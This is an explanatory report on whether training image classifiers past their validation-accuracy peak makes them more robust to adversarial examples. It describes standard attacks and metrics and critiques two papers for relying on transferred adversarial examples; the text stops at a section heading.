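# Training past the validation peak and adversarial robustness in image classifiers

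## What do overfitting and adversarial robustness mean for an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. In some experiments, training a classifier past the point where it does best on new pictures made it harder to fool, but also made it misclassify ordinary pictures more often.

Researchers have known since the early 2010s that a change too small for a person to notice can fool an accurate classifier into giving a wrong answer. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier withstands such changes. Overfitting, an older idea, is when a classifier does well on the pictures it trained on and badly on others. Results on how the two relate are hard to compare unless it is clear which point in training each result refers to and how failures were counted.

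### Three events on a training curve

The classifiers in this report are neural networks, which use a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an image's pixel values into one score per class. These scores are called logits, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class. An image with probability 0.99 on the correct class adds about 0.01 to the loss, and one with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3. One pass through all the training images is an epoch. Researchers often save the weights after each epoch as a checkpoint.

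A network with enough weights can memorise its training data. *Lecture 9*, Grosse's university course notes on generalisation, gives the example of a set of handwritten digits in which every 9 happens to have pixel 122 switched on and no other digit does. A network could label all those 9s correctly from that one pixel and then fail on a new 9. To detect this, researchers split their data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to make choices such as the size of the network or the length of training, and the test set to measure the final score. The validation and test sets have to be separate because a choice tuned on the test pictures will suit those pictures in particular, and the score will then overstate how well the network does on new ones.

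Early stopping is one such choice. The experimenter ends training when the error on the validation set stops improving. Because that error fluctuates from epoch to epoch, the usual rule is to wait several epochs before stopping. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes stopping once the validation error has failed to drop by more than a small amount for a set number of epochs. The experiments behind the claim don't use early stopping and continue training past that point.

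An imagined network, followed for 300 epochs, shows what can happen then.

| Epoch | Training accuracy | Training loss | Validation accuracy | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72% | 0.80 | 70% | |
| 12 | 88% | 0.35 | 78% | Validation peak |
| 30 | 97% | 0.09 | 75% | |
| 60 | 100% | 0.02 | 73% | Training error reaches zero |
| 300 | 100% | 0.0001 | 73% | Training loss is close to zero |

In the overfitting regime, between epochs 12 and 60, training accuracy rises while validation accuracy falls. From epoch 60 the network is in the zero-error phase, where it classifies every training picture correctly. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) named this phase the "terminal phase of training". The weights keep changing because cross-entropy reaches zero only when the probability on the correct class reaches one. In the table, that probability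 rises from a typical 0.98 at epoch 60 to 0.9999 at epoch 300.

The second and third events can occur without any fall in validation accuracy. A second network could have the same training figures but validation accuracies of 68%, 74%, 77%, 78% and 79%. Its training error would still reach zero at epoch 60 and its loss would still shrink to almost nothing, but its validation peak would be the last epoch. *Dive into Deep Learning* explains that modern networks routinely fit every training picture, and that further epochs can still lower the error on new ones. Early stopping matters a great deal when some training labels are wrong, but rather little when the labels are right and the classes are distinct. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) lists better generalisation among the benefits that earlier experiments found in the zero-error phase. Results about that phase therefore do not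 necessarily apply to the overfitting regime.

A network can be badly overfitted without reaching zero training error. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) trained a network for 50 epochs, and it ended with 98% accuracy on its training pictures and 80% on validation pictures. They described it as significantly overfitted, referring to the gap between the two figures. The gap doesn't show whether the network had passed its validation peak, which depends on whether validation accuracy was higher at an earlier epoch.

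Validation loss is a poor substitute for validation accuracy here, because it can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a network misclassifies a validation image, giving the correct class a probability of 0.1, and more training lowers that to 0.001. The loss on that image triples, from 2.3 to 6.9, but accuracy doesn't change. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) argues that continuing to train after the training error reaches zero can help even while validation loss rises. Below, "validation peak" always refers to accuracy.

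### Adversarial examples and the size of a perturbation

In the best-known adversarial example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph of a panda that a network labelled correctly with 57.7% confidence and shifted its pixel values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The network then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

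Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give a general definition of an adversarial example. Given a distance measure, a radius ε, and an image x that the classifier correctly assigns to class c, an adversarial example is any valid image z that lies within distance ε of x and that the classifier assigns to a class other than c.

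Nearly all the work on this question uses one of two distances, both computed on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker with an L-infinity radius of 0.03 may alter every value in the picture by up to 0.03. Turning one greyscale pixel from black to white is a change of 1 in either norm.

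Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Stanford University distributes STL-10, which is modelled on CIFAR-10 but has larger images, 96 by 96 pixels, and far fewer labelled ones. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists 5,000 labelled images for training, 8,000 for testing and another 100,000 without labels.

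For CIFAR-10 the usual L-infinity radius is 8/255, or about 0.031. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used this radius, expressed as 8 on the 0-to-255 scale of image files. This report compares every later figure with it. A radius of 0.1 is more than three times as large, and a radius of 0.3 is nearly ten times as large. Above 0.5, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier could identify. Radii of 0.25 or 0.3 are common for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but people can still read those digits after such a change because the pictures are close to pure black and white, a margin of contrast that photographs lack.

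The size of a perturbation depends on the pixel scale as well as the stated radius. Goodfellow and colleagues report an error rate of 87.15% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.1, but they had rescaled the images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so their radius is not equivalent to 0.1 on the usual scale. L2 distances also grow with image size. Moving every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and about 5.2 on an STL-10 image, which has 27,648.

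Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, to explain why so small a change can have an effect. If the attacker moves each of n values by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, and the weights have average size m, the score shifts by ε × m × n. For a CIFAR-10 image at the usual radius, that is about 96m, whereas switching a single value from 0 to 1 would shift the score by only about m. The effect is large because thousands of small changes add up, and Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply.

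### How the attacks work

Four of the standard attacks use gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for each pixel value, whether a small increase or decrease would raise the loss, and how steeply. Computing it requires the network's weights. An attack computed on the same model that is being tested is called a white-box attack.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, computes the gradient once and, in a single step, moves every pixel value by the full radius in whichever direction raises the loss, giving x + ε · sign(∇L). This is the worst possible perturbation within the radius for a linear two-class model, but an approximation for a network, because the gradient may change within a distance ε of the original picture.

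Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step on a smaller scale. It usually starts from a random point within the radius, then repeatedly computes the gradient, takes a short step, and moves any value outside the permitted range back into it. PGD can be a much stronger attack than FGSM. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images to 95.2% accuracy. At radius 8/255, it classified 32.7% of the test images correctly under FGSM but only 3.5% under PGD, so testing with FGSM alone would have greatly overstated its robustness.

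*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the smallest L2 change that alters the classifier's answer, instead of using a fixed radius. For a linear two-class model f(x) = w·x + b, the exact distance to the boundary between the classes is |f(x)| / ‖w‖, and the shortest path to it runs along w. DeepFool approximates the network as linear at the current point, steps to the nearest of the approximate boundaries, and repeats until the class changes. It then lengthens the whole perturbation slightly, by 2% in the original experiments, to make sure the image crosses the boundary. The procedure is greedy and may miss the true minimum, but it comes much closer than FGSM does. On a small CIFAR-10 network, its perturbations averaged 3% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 13% for FGSM at the smallest radius that caused 90% of the images to be misclassified.

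The Carlini-Wagner attack also looks for a small perturbation, but is slower and more thorough. It minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant c times a penalty that stays positive until the image is misclassified. In the common untargeted form, the penalty is the logit gap (the correct class's score minus the highest other score), cut off at zero. The attack fails if c is too small and produces a needlessly large perturbation if c is too large, so Carlini and Wagner searched over c in 20 rounds, with up to 10,000 optimisation steps in each. They also compared seven possible penalties and found a factor of three between the best and the worst, which shows how much the details of an attack can matter.

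Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody testing a defence can weaken the test by tuning it badly. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, starting at twice the radius and halving it when progress stalls. One raises the cross-entropy, and the other raises a ratio of differences between logits. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead makes up to 5,000 queries to the network. This guards against gradient masking, where gradients mislead or stall an attack and a vulnerable model looks robust. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, robust accuracy was lower than published in all but two cases, and lower by more than ten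 percentage points for 13 models. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has since adopted AutoAttack for more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

An experimenter can also compute a perturbed image on one model and test another model on it. Such a transferred adversarial example is usually a much weaker test than a direct attack, so a model can classify transferred images well and still fail badly when attacked directly. Mądry and colleagues measured the difference on a network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 50.0% on images made by running seven steps of PGD on the network itself. The network correctly classified 64.2% of the images made by running the same attack on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% of those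 made on a copy with ordinary training.

### Counting the failures

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and radius. For example, if a model correctly classifies 7,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and 40% of those (2,800) remain correct under attack, its clean accuracy is 70% and its robust accuracy is 28%. The 3,000 images it misclassified without an attack count as failures because the attacker does not need to perturb them, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. Robust accuracy measured with any attack is an upper limit on the model's real robustness, because a stronger attack might find errors that a weaker one missed.

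Attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong, so it depends on which images the experimenter attacks. For the model above, it is 60% if the experimenter attacks only the 7,000 images the model classified correctly before the attack, and 72% if the experimenter attacks the whole test set. Papers use both conventions.

The success rate measured only on correctly classified images can hide a loss of clean accuracy. Suppose the same network, at an earlier checkpoint, had 80% clean accuracy and kept 36% of its correct answers under the same attack. The attack's success rate on correctly classified images was then 64%. By the later checkpoint it has fallen to 60%, which looks like a gain in robustness. But the network now classifies fewer clean images correctly, and the number it gets right under attack has dropped from 2,880 to 2,800.

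This pattern is plausible in practice because the images that a network only barely classifies correctly tend to be the easiest to attack, and they are also the most likely to be misclassified when clean accuracy drops. Once misclassified, they are no longer counted, so the remaining images are harder to attack on average even if the network's behavior on them hasn't changed. Comparing two checkpoints on the images that both classify correctly removes this effect, but only robust accuracy over the whole test set also accounts for the unperturbed images that the later checkpoint gets wrong.

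## What did the first experiments on overfitting and robustness show?

The claim that overfitting makes an image classifier harder to fool comes mainly from two papers by one Spanish research group. Deniz and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to adversarial examples can be improved with overfitting*, gave a theoretical argument and tested it on two kinds of classifier. Pedraza, Deniz and Bueno (2021), in *On the Relationship between Generalization and Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, then followed a neural network through every epoch of training, once with overfitting and once without. Both papers report that overfitted classifiers resisted adversarial examples better but did worse on ordinary test images. However, in both papers the researchers made the adversarial examples using a different model or checkpoint from the overfitted one they tested, which alone could produce most of the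 reported effect.

### The argument from bias and variance

Statisticians divide a model's error into bias and variance. Bias is error from a model being too rigid to follow its data, and it appears as mistakes on the training set. Variance is error from a model being flexible enough to overfit. Fitting the data more closely usually lowers bias and raises variance.

Deniz and colleagues observe that an attacker can make adversarial examples from training images as well as test images, and that the perturbation can be extremely small. As the perturbation shrinks towards zero, the perturbed image approaches the original training image. A network that misclassifies it is therefore much like one that misclassifies its own training set, which is a sign of high bias. Fitting the training data more closely reduces bias, so they argue that an overfitted network should make fewer errors on adversarial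 examples, though more on ordinary new images. This prediction contradicts several earlier papers, which blamed adversarial examples on overfitting and recommended smoother boundaries between classes.

The step to a distance of zero is the weak point. If a network's scores change continuously with the pixels, and it classifies a training image correctly by some positive logit gap, then its prediction stays the same within a small region around that image. Adversarial examples start at the edge of that region. Zero training error guarantees that such a region exists around every training image, but not how wide it is. Two networks could both have zero training error, with boundaries at a typical L2 distance of 0.1 from the images in one and 1.0 in the other, and the second would be far more robust.

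Deniz and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They accept that deep networks can have adversarial examples even when the training loss is close to zero, but reply that having adversarial examples is only "akin to" having a high training error. They argue that removing adversarial examples would require both a close fit and good generalisation. This position is more cautious, but it no longer predicts that a closer fit will be enough.

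The argument is also about training images, whereas the experiments perturb test images, and protection around training images doesn't necessarily extend to test images. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) found that, on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, an attack's success on test images correlated strongly with their distance from the training set.

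### Nearest neighbours with a falling K

Deniz and colleagues first tested the idea on a K-nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores the training images and gives a new image the most common class among the K stored images closest to it. At K = 1 it labels every training image correctly, because each is its own nearest neighbour, but one unusual training image can decide the label of every new image close to it. With a larger K, other neighbours can outvote the unusual image, so lowering K is a simple way to make the classifier overfit. The bias argument is most convincing here, because at K = 1 an attacker must move a training image at least half the distance to the nearest stored image of another class before its label changes.

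*Adversarial Examples are a Manifestation of the Fitting-Generalization Trade-off* (Deniz, Vallez and Bueno, 2019) had already reported an experiment of this kind, which the 2020 paper repeated on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a corrected method. Deniz and colleagues took the test images that a nearest-neighbour classifier labelled correctly using seven neighbours (K = 7). They perturbed these images with FGSM, DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner attack and HopSkipJump, which uses only a model's predicted labels. They computed all the attacks on a separate neural network and kept only the perturbed images that the nearest-neighbour classifier also misclassified. Its accuracy on this set was therefore 0% at K = 7, and it rose when they lowered K to 5, 3 and 1.

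Accuracy that starts at 0% can only rise, so the experiment needed a control. Deniz and colleagues used the ordinary test images that the classifier got wrong at K = 7, which they called the fail subset. Accuracy on these images also started at 0% and rose as K fell, but more slowly than on the adversarial set. The difference between the two trends was statistically significant. Accuracy on the full test set hardly changed.

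The control does not make the two sets comparable, because adversarial images tend to lie close to the boundary and many ordinary errors do not. If there are only two classes and the seven nearest neighbours of a misclassified image come in random order of distance, the chance that a smaller K corrects the mistake depends only on how close the vote was.

| Vote at K = 7 | Correct at K = 7 | Correct at K = 5 | Correct at K = 3 | Correct at K = 1 |
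|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 for the wrong class | 0% | 29% | 37% | 43% |
| 5 to 2 for the wrong class | 0% | 0% | 14% | 29% |
| 6 to 1 for the wrong class | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% |

The correct label probably lost by 4 votes to 3 on an image that only just fooled the classifier, while it may have lost by 6 to 1 on an ordinary error. The adversarial set would then recover faster as K falls, as it did in the experiment, even if small values of K gave no protection. But a perturbed image that the classifier labels correctly by 4 votes to 3 has a 43% chance of becoming an error at K = 1. Deniz and colleagues kept only the images that fooled the classifier at K = 7, so their figures include the gains from lowering K but not the losses.

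A fairer test is to attack the classifier separately at each value of K and measure how large a perturbation is needed to fool it. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020) did this for handwritten 3s and 5s, using an attack designed for nearest neighbours. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) covers 8s and 0s, and gives a lower bound, a distance within which no adversarial example can exist. The table shows average L2 distances.

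| K | 3s and 5s: attack | 8s and 0s: attack | 8s and 0s: lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 2.49 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 2.97 | 3.09 | 2.23 |
| 5 | 3.09 | 3.42 | 2.20 |
| 7 | | 3.64 | 2.19 |
| 9 | | 3.79 | 2.18 |

In both experiments the attacks needed larger perturbations as K rose, so the classifier that overfitted most was the easiest to fool. This is the opposite of what Deniz and colleagues concluded, but it isn't proof, because the attacks may miss smaller perturbations when K is above 1. The number of neighbour combinations to check then grows so quickly that the attacks try only the promising ones. At K = 9 the true average perturbation could be anywhere from 2.18 to 3.79, so it could be smaller than at K = 1, where it is between 2.27 and 2.49.

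Theoretical results partly support both sides. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses a framework modelled on bias and variance. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) summarises one of the 2017 paper's results, which is that nearest neighbours become robust where even an ideal classifier would be unsure of the labels, once K grows in proportion to √(dn log n), for n training images with d pixel values each. For MNIST that expression is about 23,000, so the result has little bearing on the choice between K = 1 and K = 7. The 2019 paper also reports that a single nearest neighbour is robust where every label is certain. Clean, well-separated images fit that condition, so this result gives some support to the intuition of Deniz and colleagues for such images.

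The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier also compares well with a neural network on easy data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* reports that when an attacker could change each pixel of an MNIST digit by up to 0.1, the error rate was 27% for the single nearest neighbour and 82% for a small convolutional network. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the error rates were 78% and 82%, and the nearest-neighbour classifier already got 23% of the unperturbed images wrong. These results compare two kinds of classifier, so they don't show what happens when one classifier fits its data more closely.

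### A small network trained past its peak

For the second experiment, Deniz and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network designed in the 1990s, on CIFAR-10 for 35 epochs. They used the Adam optimiser, a common method for adjusting the size of each weight update, with batches of 32 images and a learning rate of 0.003, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Training accuracy rose throughout, but test accuracy peaked at about epoch 5 and then slowly declined, so the network was overfitting for most of the run. They left MNIST out of this experiment because the network's test accuracy on it was already close to 100%.

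Deniz and colleagues used the same method as before, but compared epochs instead of values of K. They took the test images that the network classified correctly at its peak, perturbed them until that checkpoint got them wrong, and showed the perturbed images to the checkpoints from other epochs. They again used a fail subset, the unperturbed images that the peak checkpoint had misclassified. They repeated the procedure with different random divisions of the data into training and test sets, and for each run they calculated how much accuracy changed between the peak and epoch 35.

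Accuracy on the adversarial images rose after the peak while accuracy on the test set fell. Deniz and colleagues compared the two changes with Welch's t test, which estimates how often a difference this large would arise by chance if the true averages were equal. The p value was 0.00048 for the FGSM images and 0.057 for the DeepFool images. They described the difference in trends as statistically significant, but the DeepFool p value is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

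Even the FGSM result is weak evidence, because the experiment's design determined which way test accuracy and adversarial accuracy could change. Deniz and colleagues defined the peak as the epoch with the highest test accuracy, so test accuracy at epoch 35 could only be the same or lower. They chose adversarial images that the peak checkpoint misclassified, so accuracy on those images could only be the same or higher. A network whose decision boundary moved at random after epoch 5 would show the same pattern.

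Comparing the adversarial set with the fail subset is more informative, since accuracy starts at zero on both. Deniz and colleagues report that accuracy followed a similar path on the two sets and rose further on the adversarial one. But the objection from the nearest-neighbour test applies here too. An attack such as DeepFool stops almost as soon as it crosses the boundary, so a small shift in the boundary is enough to restore the correct answer, whereas an ordinary misclassified image may lie deep inside the wrong class.

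The difference between the two attacks is also hard to reconcile with the theory. If the bias argument were right, a closer fit to the training data should help most with the smallest perturbations. DeepFool's images were closer to the originals than FGSM's, which had a radius of 0.1, yet accuracy recovered less on the DeepFool images. Deniz and colleagues take the smaller distances to be consistent with their account but don't explain the weaker recovery. They report the same general trend on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

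### The comparison between two training regimes

Pedraza and colleagues wanted to improve on the earlier work by following robustness through all the epochs instead of comparing two, and by adding a run that did not overfit. They trained a LeNet network on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, again for 35 epochs. They divided each training set into five parts, or folds, and trained five times, holding out a different fold for validation each time. Each network learned from 40,000 CIFAR-10 images or 4,000 STL-10 images, and the published curves show the average and spread over the five runs.

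In normal training, validation accuracy kept climbing and the best checkpoint was usually the last. To make the network overfit, the researchers raised the learning rate to 0.0024. Training accuracy then levelled off at roughly 90 to 100%, while validation accuracy peaked between epochs 5 and 10 and slowly declined. The researchers plot this decline but don't state its size in the text, so it is hard to weigh the loss of accuracy against any gain in robustness.

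The researchers used FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack to perturb the test images that each run's network classified correctly at its validation peak. They then measured the attack success rate of the same perturbed images on every other checkpoint from that run. Because the set of images stayed the same throughout a run, a fall in the success rate could not come from a shrinking set of correctly classified images.

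The main result came from the Carlini-Wagner attack, whose success rate in the normal regime was low in the early epochs and rose towards the end of training. In the overfitting regime, its success rate was highest around the validation peak and then settled at 50 to 60%. Pedraza and colleagues concluded that a network becomes less robust as it learns to generalise, and that overfitting stops this decline and even reverses it. The FGSM and PGD attacks succeeded throughout training in both regimes.

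### What the transferred examples measure

All of these success rates except the one at the peak are for transferred adversarial examples. Pedraza and colleagues defend the method by arguing that examples should transfer well between the checkpoints because they all share one architecture. But the examples are certain to fool the checkpoint used to make them, and that checkpoint came last in the normal regime and early in the overfitting regime. If transfer simply gets worse the further apart two checkpoints are in training, success will rise over the normal run and fall over the overfitted one.

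In an invented example of the problem, two checkpoints from epochs 5 and 35 are equally easy to fool. A direct Carlini-Wagner attack succeeds on every image at either checkpoint, with an average L2 perturbation of 0.45. Adversarial images made on one checkpoint fool the other 55% of the time.

| Checkpoint tested | Average perturbation in a direct attack | Success of examples made at epoch 5 | Success of examples made at epoch 35 |
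|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 5 | 0.45 | 100% | 55% |
| Epoch 35 | 0.45 | 55% | 100% |

The network's actual robustness is the same wherever the validation peak falls, but the apparent trend depends on the peak's position. If the peak is at epoch 35, the success rate of adversarial examples made there rises from 55% to 100%, and the network appears to become more vulnerable. If the peak is at epoch 5, the rate falls from 100% to 55%, and the network appears to become more robust.

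This explanation is more plausible because of how the Carlini-Wagner attack works. Pedraza and colleagues set its confidence parameter to the minimum, so the attack searches for images only just over the boundary. Suppose the boundary is 0.45 from an image in a given direction and the attack puts the perturbed copy at 0.46. If later training moves the boundary to 0.48 in that direction, the network classifies the copy correctly again. An attacker could still fool it with a perturbation of 0.49, or a smaller one in another direction. If boundaries moved outward about as often as inward, roughly half of the copies would return to the correct side, and the success rate would settle near 50%. The observed 50 to 60% is what one would expect with no gain in robustness, though the match may be a coincidence, since real boundaries don't move at random.

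The same reasoning explains why FGSM and PGD kept working. Their perturbations were so large that most images ended up far beyond the boundary, where a small shift made no difference. On CIFAR-10 in the overfitting regime, the average L2 distance was 8.6 for FGSM and 7.6 for PGD, compared with 0.49 for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

Checkpoints from the early epochs of the normal regime, which had fitted their training data less closely than the final one, also resisted the Carlini-Wagner examples better. Pedraza and colleagues take this as a sign that generalisation brings vulnerability, but poor transfer would produce the same result. Checkpoints with looser and closer fits thus both did better than the checkpoint under attack.

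Attacking each checkpoint directly would separate the two explanations. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed radius and will eventually fool almost any standard network, so a comparison using it should measure the size of the perturbation. Pedraza and colleagues report these sizes, but only at the validation peaks. On CIFAR-10 the average was 0.43 in the normal regime and 0.49 in the overfitting regime, and on STL-10 it was 0.97 and 0.82. The average therefore rose on one dataset and fell on the other, and both differences are small beside the standard deviations, which range from 0.48 to 2.37. The figures labelled as overfitting also come from epochs 5 to 10, before the network had overfitted much, so they can't show what overfitting did.

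### The learning rate and the radius

Pedraza and colleagues produced overfitting by raising the learning rate rather than training longer, because many more epochs would have taken too much computing time. They expected the result to resemble a long run at a low rate. That may be true of the accuracy curves, but the learning rate also affects which solution a network reaches and how far its weights move between epochs. Checkpoints that are further apart may share fewer adversarial examples, which alone could make transferred attacks succeed less often. The comparison between the regimes therefore can't separate the effect of passing the validation peak from that of the learning rate. A cleaner experiment would keep the rate fixed, train well beyond the peak, and attack checkpoints from before and after it.

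The radius for FGSM and PGD was 0.3, nearly ten times the usual one for CIFAR-10. A change that large can turn a mid-grey pixel nearly black or nearly white. Attacks at this radius almost always succeed against a standard network, so a moderate difference between checkpoints wouldn't show up in the consistently high success rates. Pedraza and colleagues recognised that these images were very far from the originals and treated the Carlini-Wagner results as the informative ones. Their main conclusion therefore depends on the attack whose examples are most sensitive to small movements of the decision boundary.

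### Scores computed afresh at each checkpoint

Pedraza and colleagues also calculated three scores directly on each checkpoint, which avoids the problem of transfer. These scores are the part of the study that could show a real change in robustness.

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) introduced loss sensitivity to measure how far a network had memorised particular images. They calculated how much a small change to a training image would have altered the loss later in training, by tracing the change's effect through the weight updates in between. Only some images had a large effect when the network was trained on real digits, but nearly all did when it was trained on random data. Pedraza and colleagues describe a simpler version that uses the gradients of the prediction for each example. On CIFAR-10, their scores ranged from 0.6 to 1.4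 in the normal regime and from 2.0 to 9.0 in the overfitting regime.

They took the increase as confirmation that the network had overfitted. But a larger gradient with respect to the image also means that a small perturbation can raise the loss more, which suggests that overfitting made the network more vulnerable. If the score is the length of that gradient, a perturbation of length 0.1 could raise the loss by about 0.14 at a score of 1.4, and by about 0.9 at a score of 9. The evidence for greater vulnerability isn't conclusive either. An overfitted network misclassifies some images with great confidence, and those images can have very large gradients. They could raise the average even if the images it classifies correctly had become no easier to attack.

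The second score, CLEVER, estimates how far an image is from the nearest adversarial example without running an attack. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, derived it from a bound on how quickly class scores can change. Let g(x) be the score of the correct class minus the score of some other class, and suppose g changes by at most L per unit of distance within a certain region. After a perturbation of size r within that region, g is at least g(x) − L × r, so it stays positive as long as r is less than g(x)/L. If g(x) is 6 and L is 12, no perturbation smaller than 0.5 can make the other class win. The smallest value of g(x)/L across all the other classes is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

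L is hard to find because nobody can check the slope at every point in the region. CLEVER measures gradients at many random points around the image, takes the largest from each batch, and uses the statistics of extreme values to estimate the true maximum. The result is only an estimate of a lower bound. If the sampling misses the steepest points, the estimate of L is too small and the network looks more robust than it is.

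In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) gave an example of this failure. He proposed rounding each pixel to one of a set number of levels before passing the image to an ordinary, vulnerable network. The output then changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER would therefore rate the network as extremely robust, although rounding to 255 levels barely changes the network's behavior. Goodfellow added that limited numerical precision can have a similar effect by rounding very small gradients to zero, and that the user gets no warning when this happens.

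Later that year, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) argued in a reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER*, that the problem was avoidable. They calculated CLEVER from the logits, which do not flatten out as softmax probabilities do, and sampled many points to get away from places where the gradient is misleading. For a rounding step, they computed the gradient as if the step were absent. On a large ImageNet network, the average score was 0.102 with rounding and 0.142 without it, so rounding no longer made the network look safer. Their method addresses Goodfellow's staircase example if the user knows about the rounding step, but it helps less if the user is unaware that anything is hiding the gradients.

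Pedraza and colleagues used a plain LeNet with no rounding step, so the staircase example doesn't apply directly. Their CLEVER scores on CIFAR-10 were similar in the normal and overfitting regimes. On STL-10, the scores stayed between 0.4 and 1.0 in the normal regime but rose from 1.0 to 5.0 in the overfitting regime. Taken at face value, this is the largest robustness gain in either paper.

The STL-10 scores look too high, however. A lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example can't exceed the distance at which an attack has found one, and Weng and colleagues used this fact to check their own scores. In the overfitting regime, the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the peak checkpoint with an average L2 perturbation of 0.82, while the CLEVER scores started at about 1.0. If the scores are L2 distances, they were already somewhat too large before the steep rise. If they are L-infinity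 distances, the mismatch is far greater, because the attack's largest change to any pixel value averaged no more than 0.06. Comparing averages can't prove that the scores are too high, but it gives a reason to distrust the later value of 5.0, for which there is no direct attack to compare. The scores may have been computed from probabilities instead of logits; Pedraza and colleagues don't specify which they used. Gradients of the probabilities shrink as a network becomes more confident, which can inflate the score even if the decision boundary doesn't move.

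The CLEVER scores also conflict with the transferred attack results in the normal regime. The scores rose slightly as training went on, which suggests growing robustness, but the transferred Carlini-Wagner examples became more successful. At least one of the measures must be wrong about the direction of change in that run.

The third score, empirical robustness, is the smallest perturbation with which a fresh FGSM attack fools the network. It stayed nearly constant in both regimes, drifting slightly down in the normal one and slightly up in the overfitting one. This is the most direct support for the claim in the two papers, because it comes from an attack on the checkpoint under test. But the effect is small, and FGSM is a weak attack that can fail when the loss on an image is close to zero.

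### Replications and related evidence

No independent replication seems to exist. Exaly, an index of academic citations, lists about a dozen works from 2020 to 2023 that cite *Robustness to adversarial examples can be improved with overfitting*, and none has a title that suggests a repeat of the experiments. Most are on unrelated subjects, such as medical imaging and pollutant chemistry. The 2021 paper, a follow-up by members of the same group, again used adversarial examples made at one checkpoint and tested on the rest.

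In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) challenged the broader idea that accuracy on new images and robustness are in conflict. They assume that realistic images occupy a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible pixel values, and they found that ordinary adversarial examples leave this surface. A network could then improve on realistic images without becoming easier to fool, because its accuracy depends on how it behaves on the surface and its robustness on how it behaves just off it. If they are right, a loss of test accuracy after the validation peak is no reason in itself to expect a gain in robustness.

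Three years before Deniz and colleagues, Arpit and colleagues searched for new adversarial examples at successive points in standard training. They measured the share of images close to a decision boundary, meaning that a differently classified image lay within a fixed L-infinity distance. Their search took repeated gradient steps and added random noise so that it would not stall where the gradient was zero. On CIFAR-10 validation images, the share of images close to a boundary was much higher for networks that memorised noise, in the form of random pixels or random labels, than for those trained on real data.

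On the training images, the share first rose and then fell. Arpit and colleagues attributed the fall to the cross-entropy loss, which keeps pushing training images away from the decision boundary after the network has learned to classify them correctly. The fall shows a gain in robustness late in training. It was measured by running a new search for adversarial examples at each stage, not by using transferred examples, but it applies to images the network had trained on.

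## Does the decision boundary keep moving away from the images after training error reaches zero?

The cross-entropy loss can't fully explain the late gain that Arpit and colleagues found, because a network can lower its loss without moving its decision boundary. Later work has established when further training must move the boundary, and several groups have measured the distance from images to the boundary late in standard training. Their measurements don't all agree, and even where the distance grew, the networks were still easy to fool at the usual perturbation radius.

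### Larger weights and turned weights

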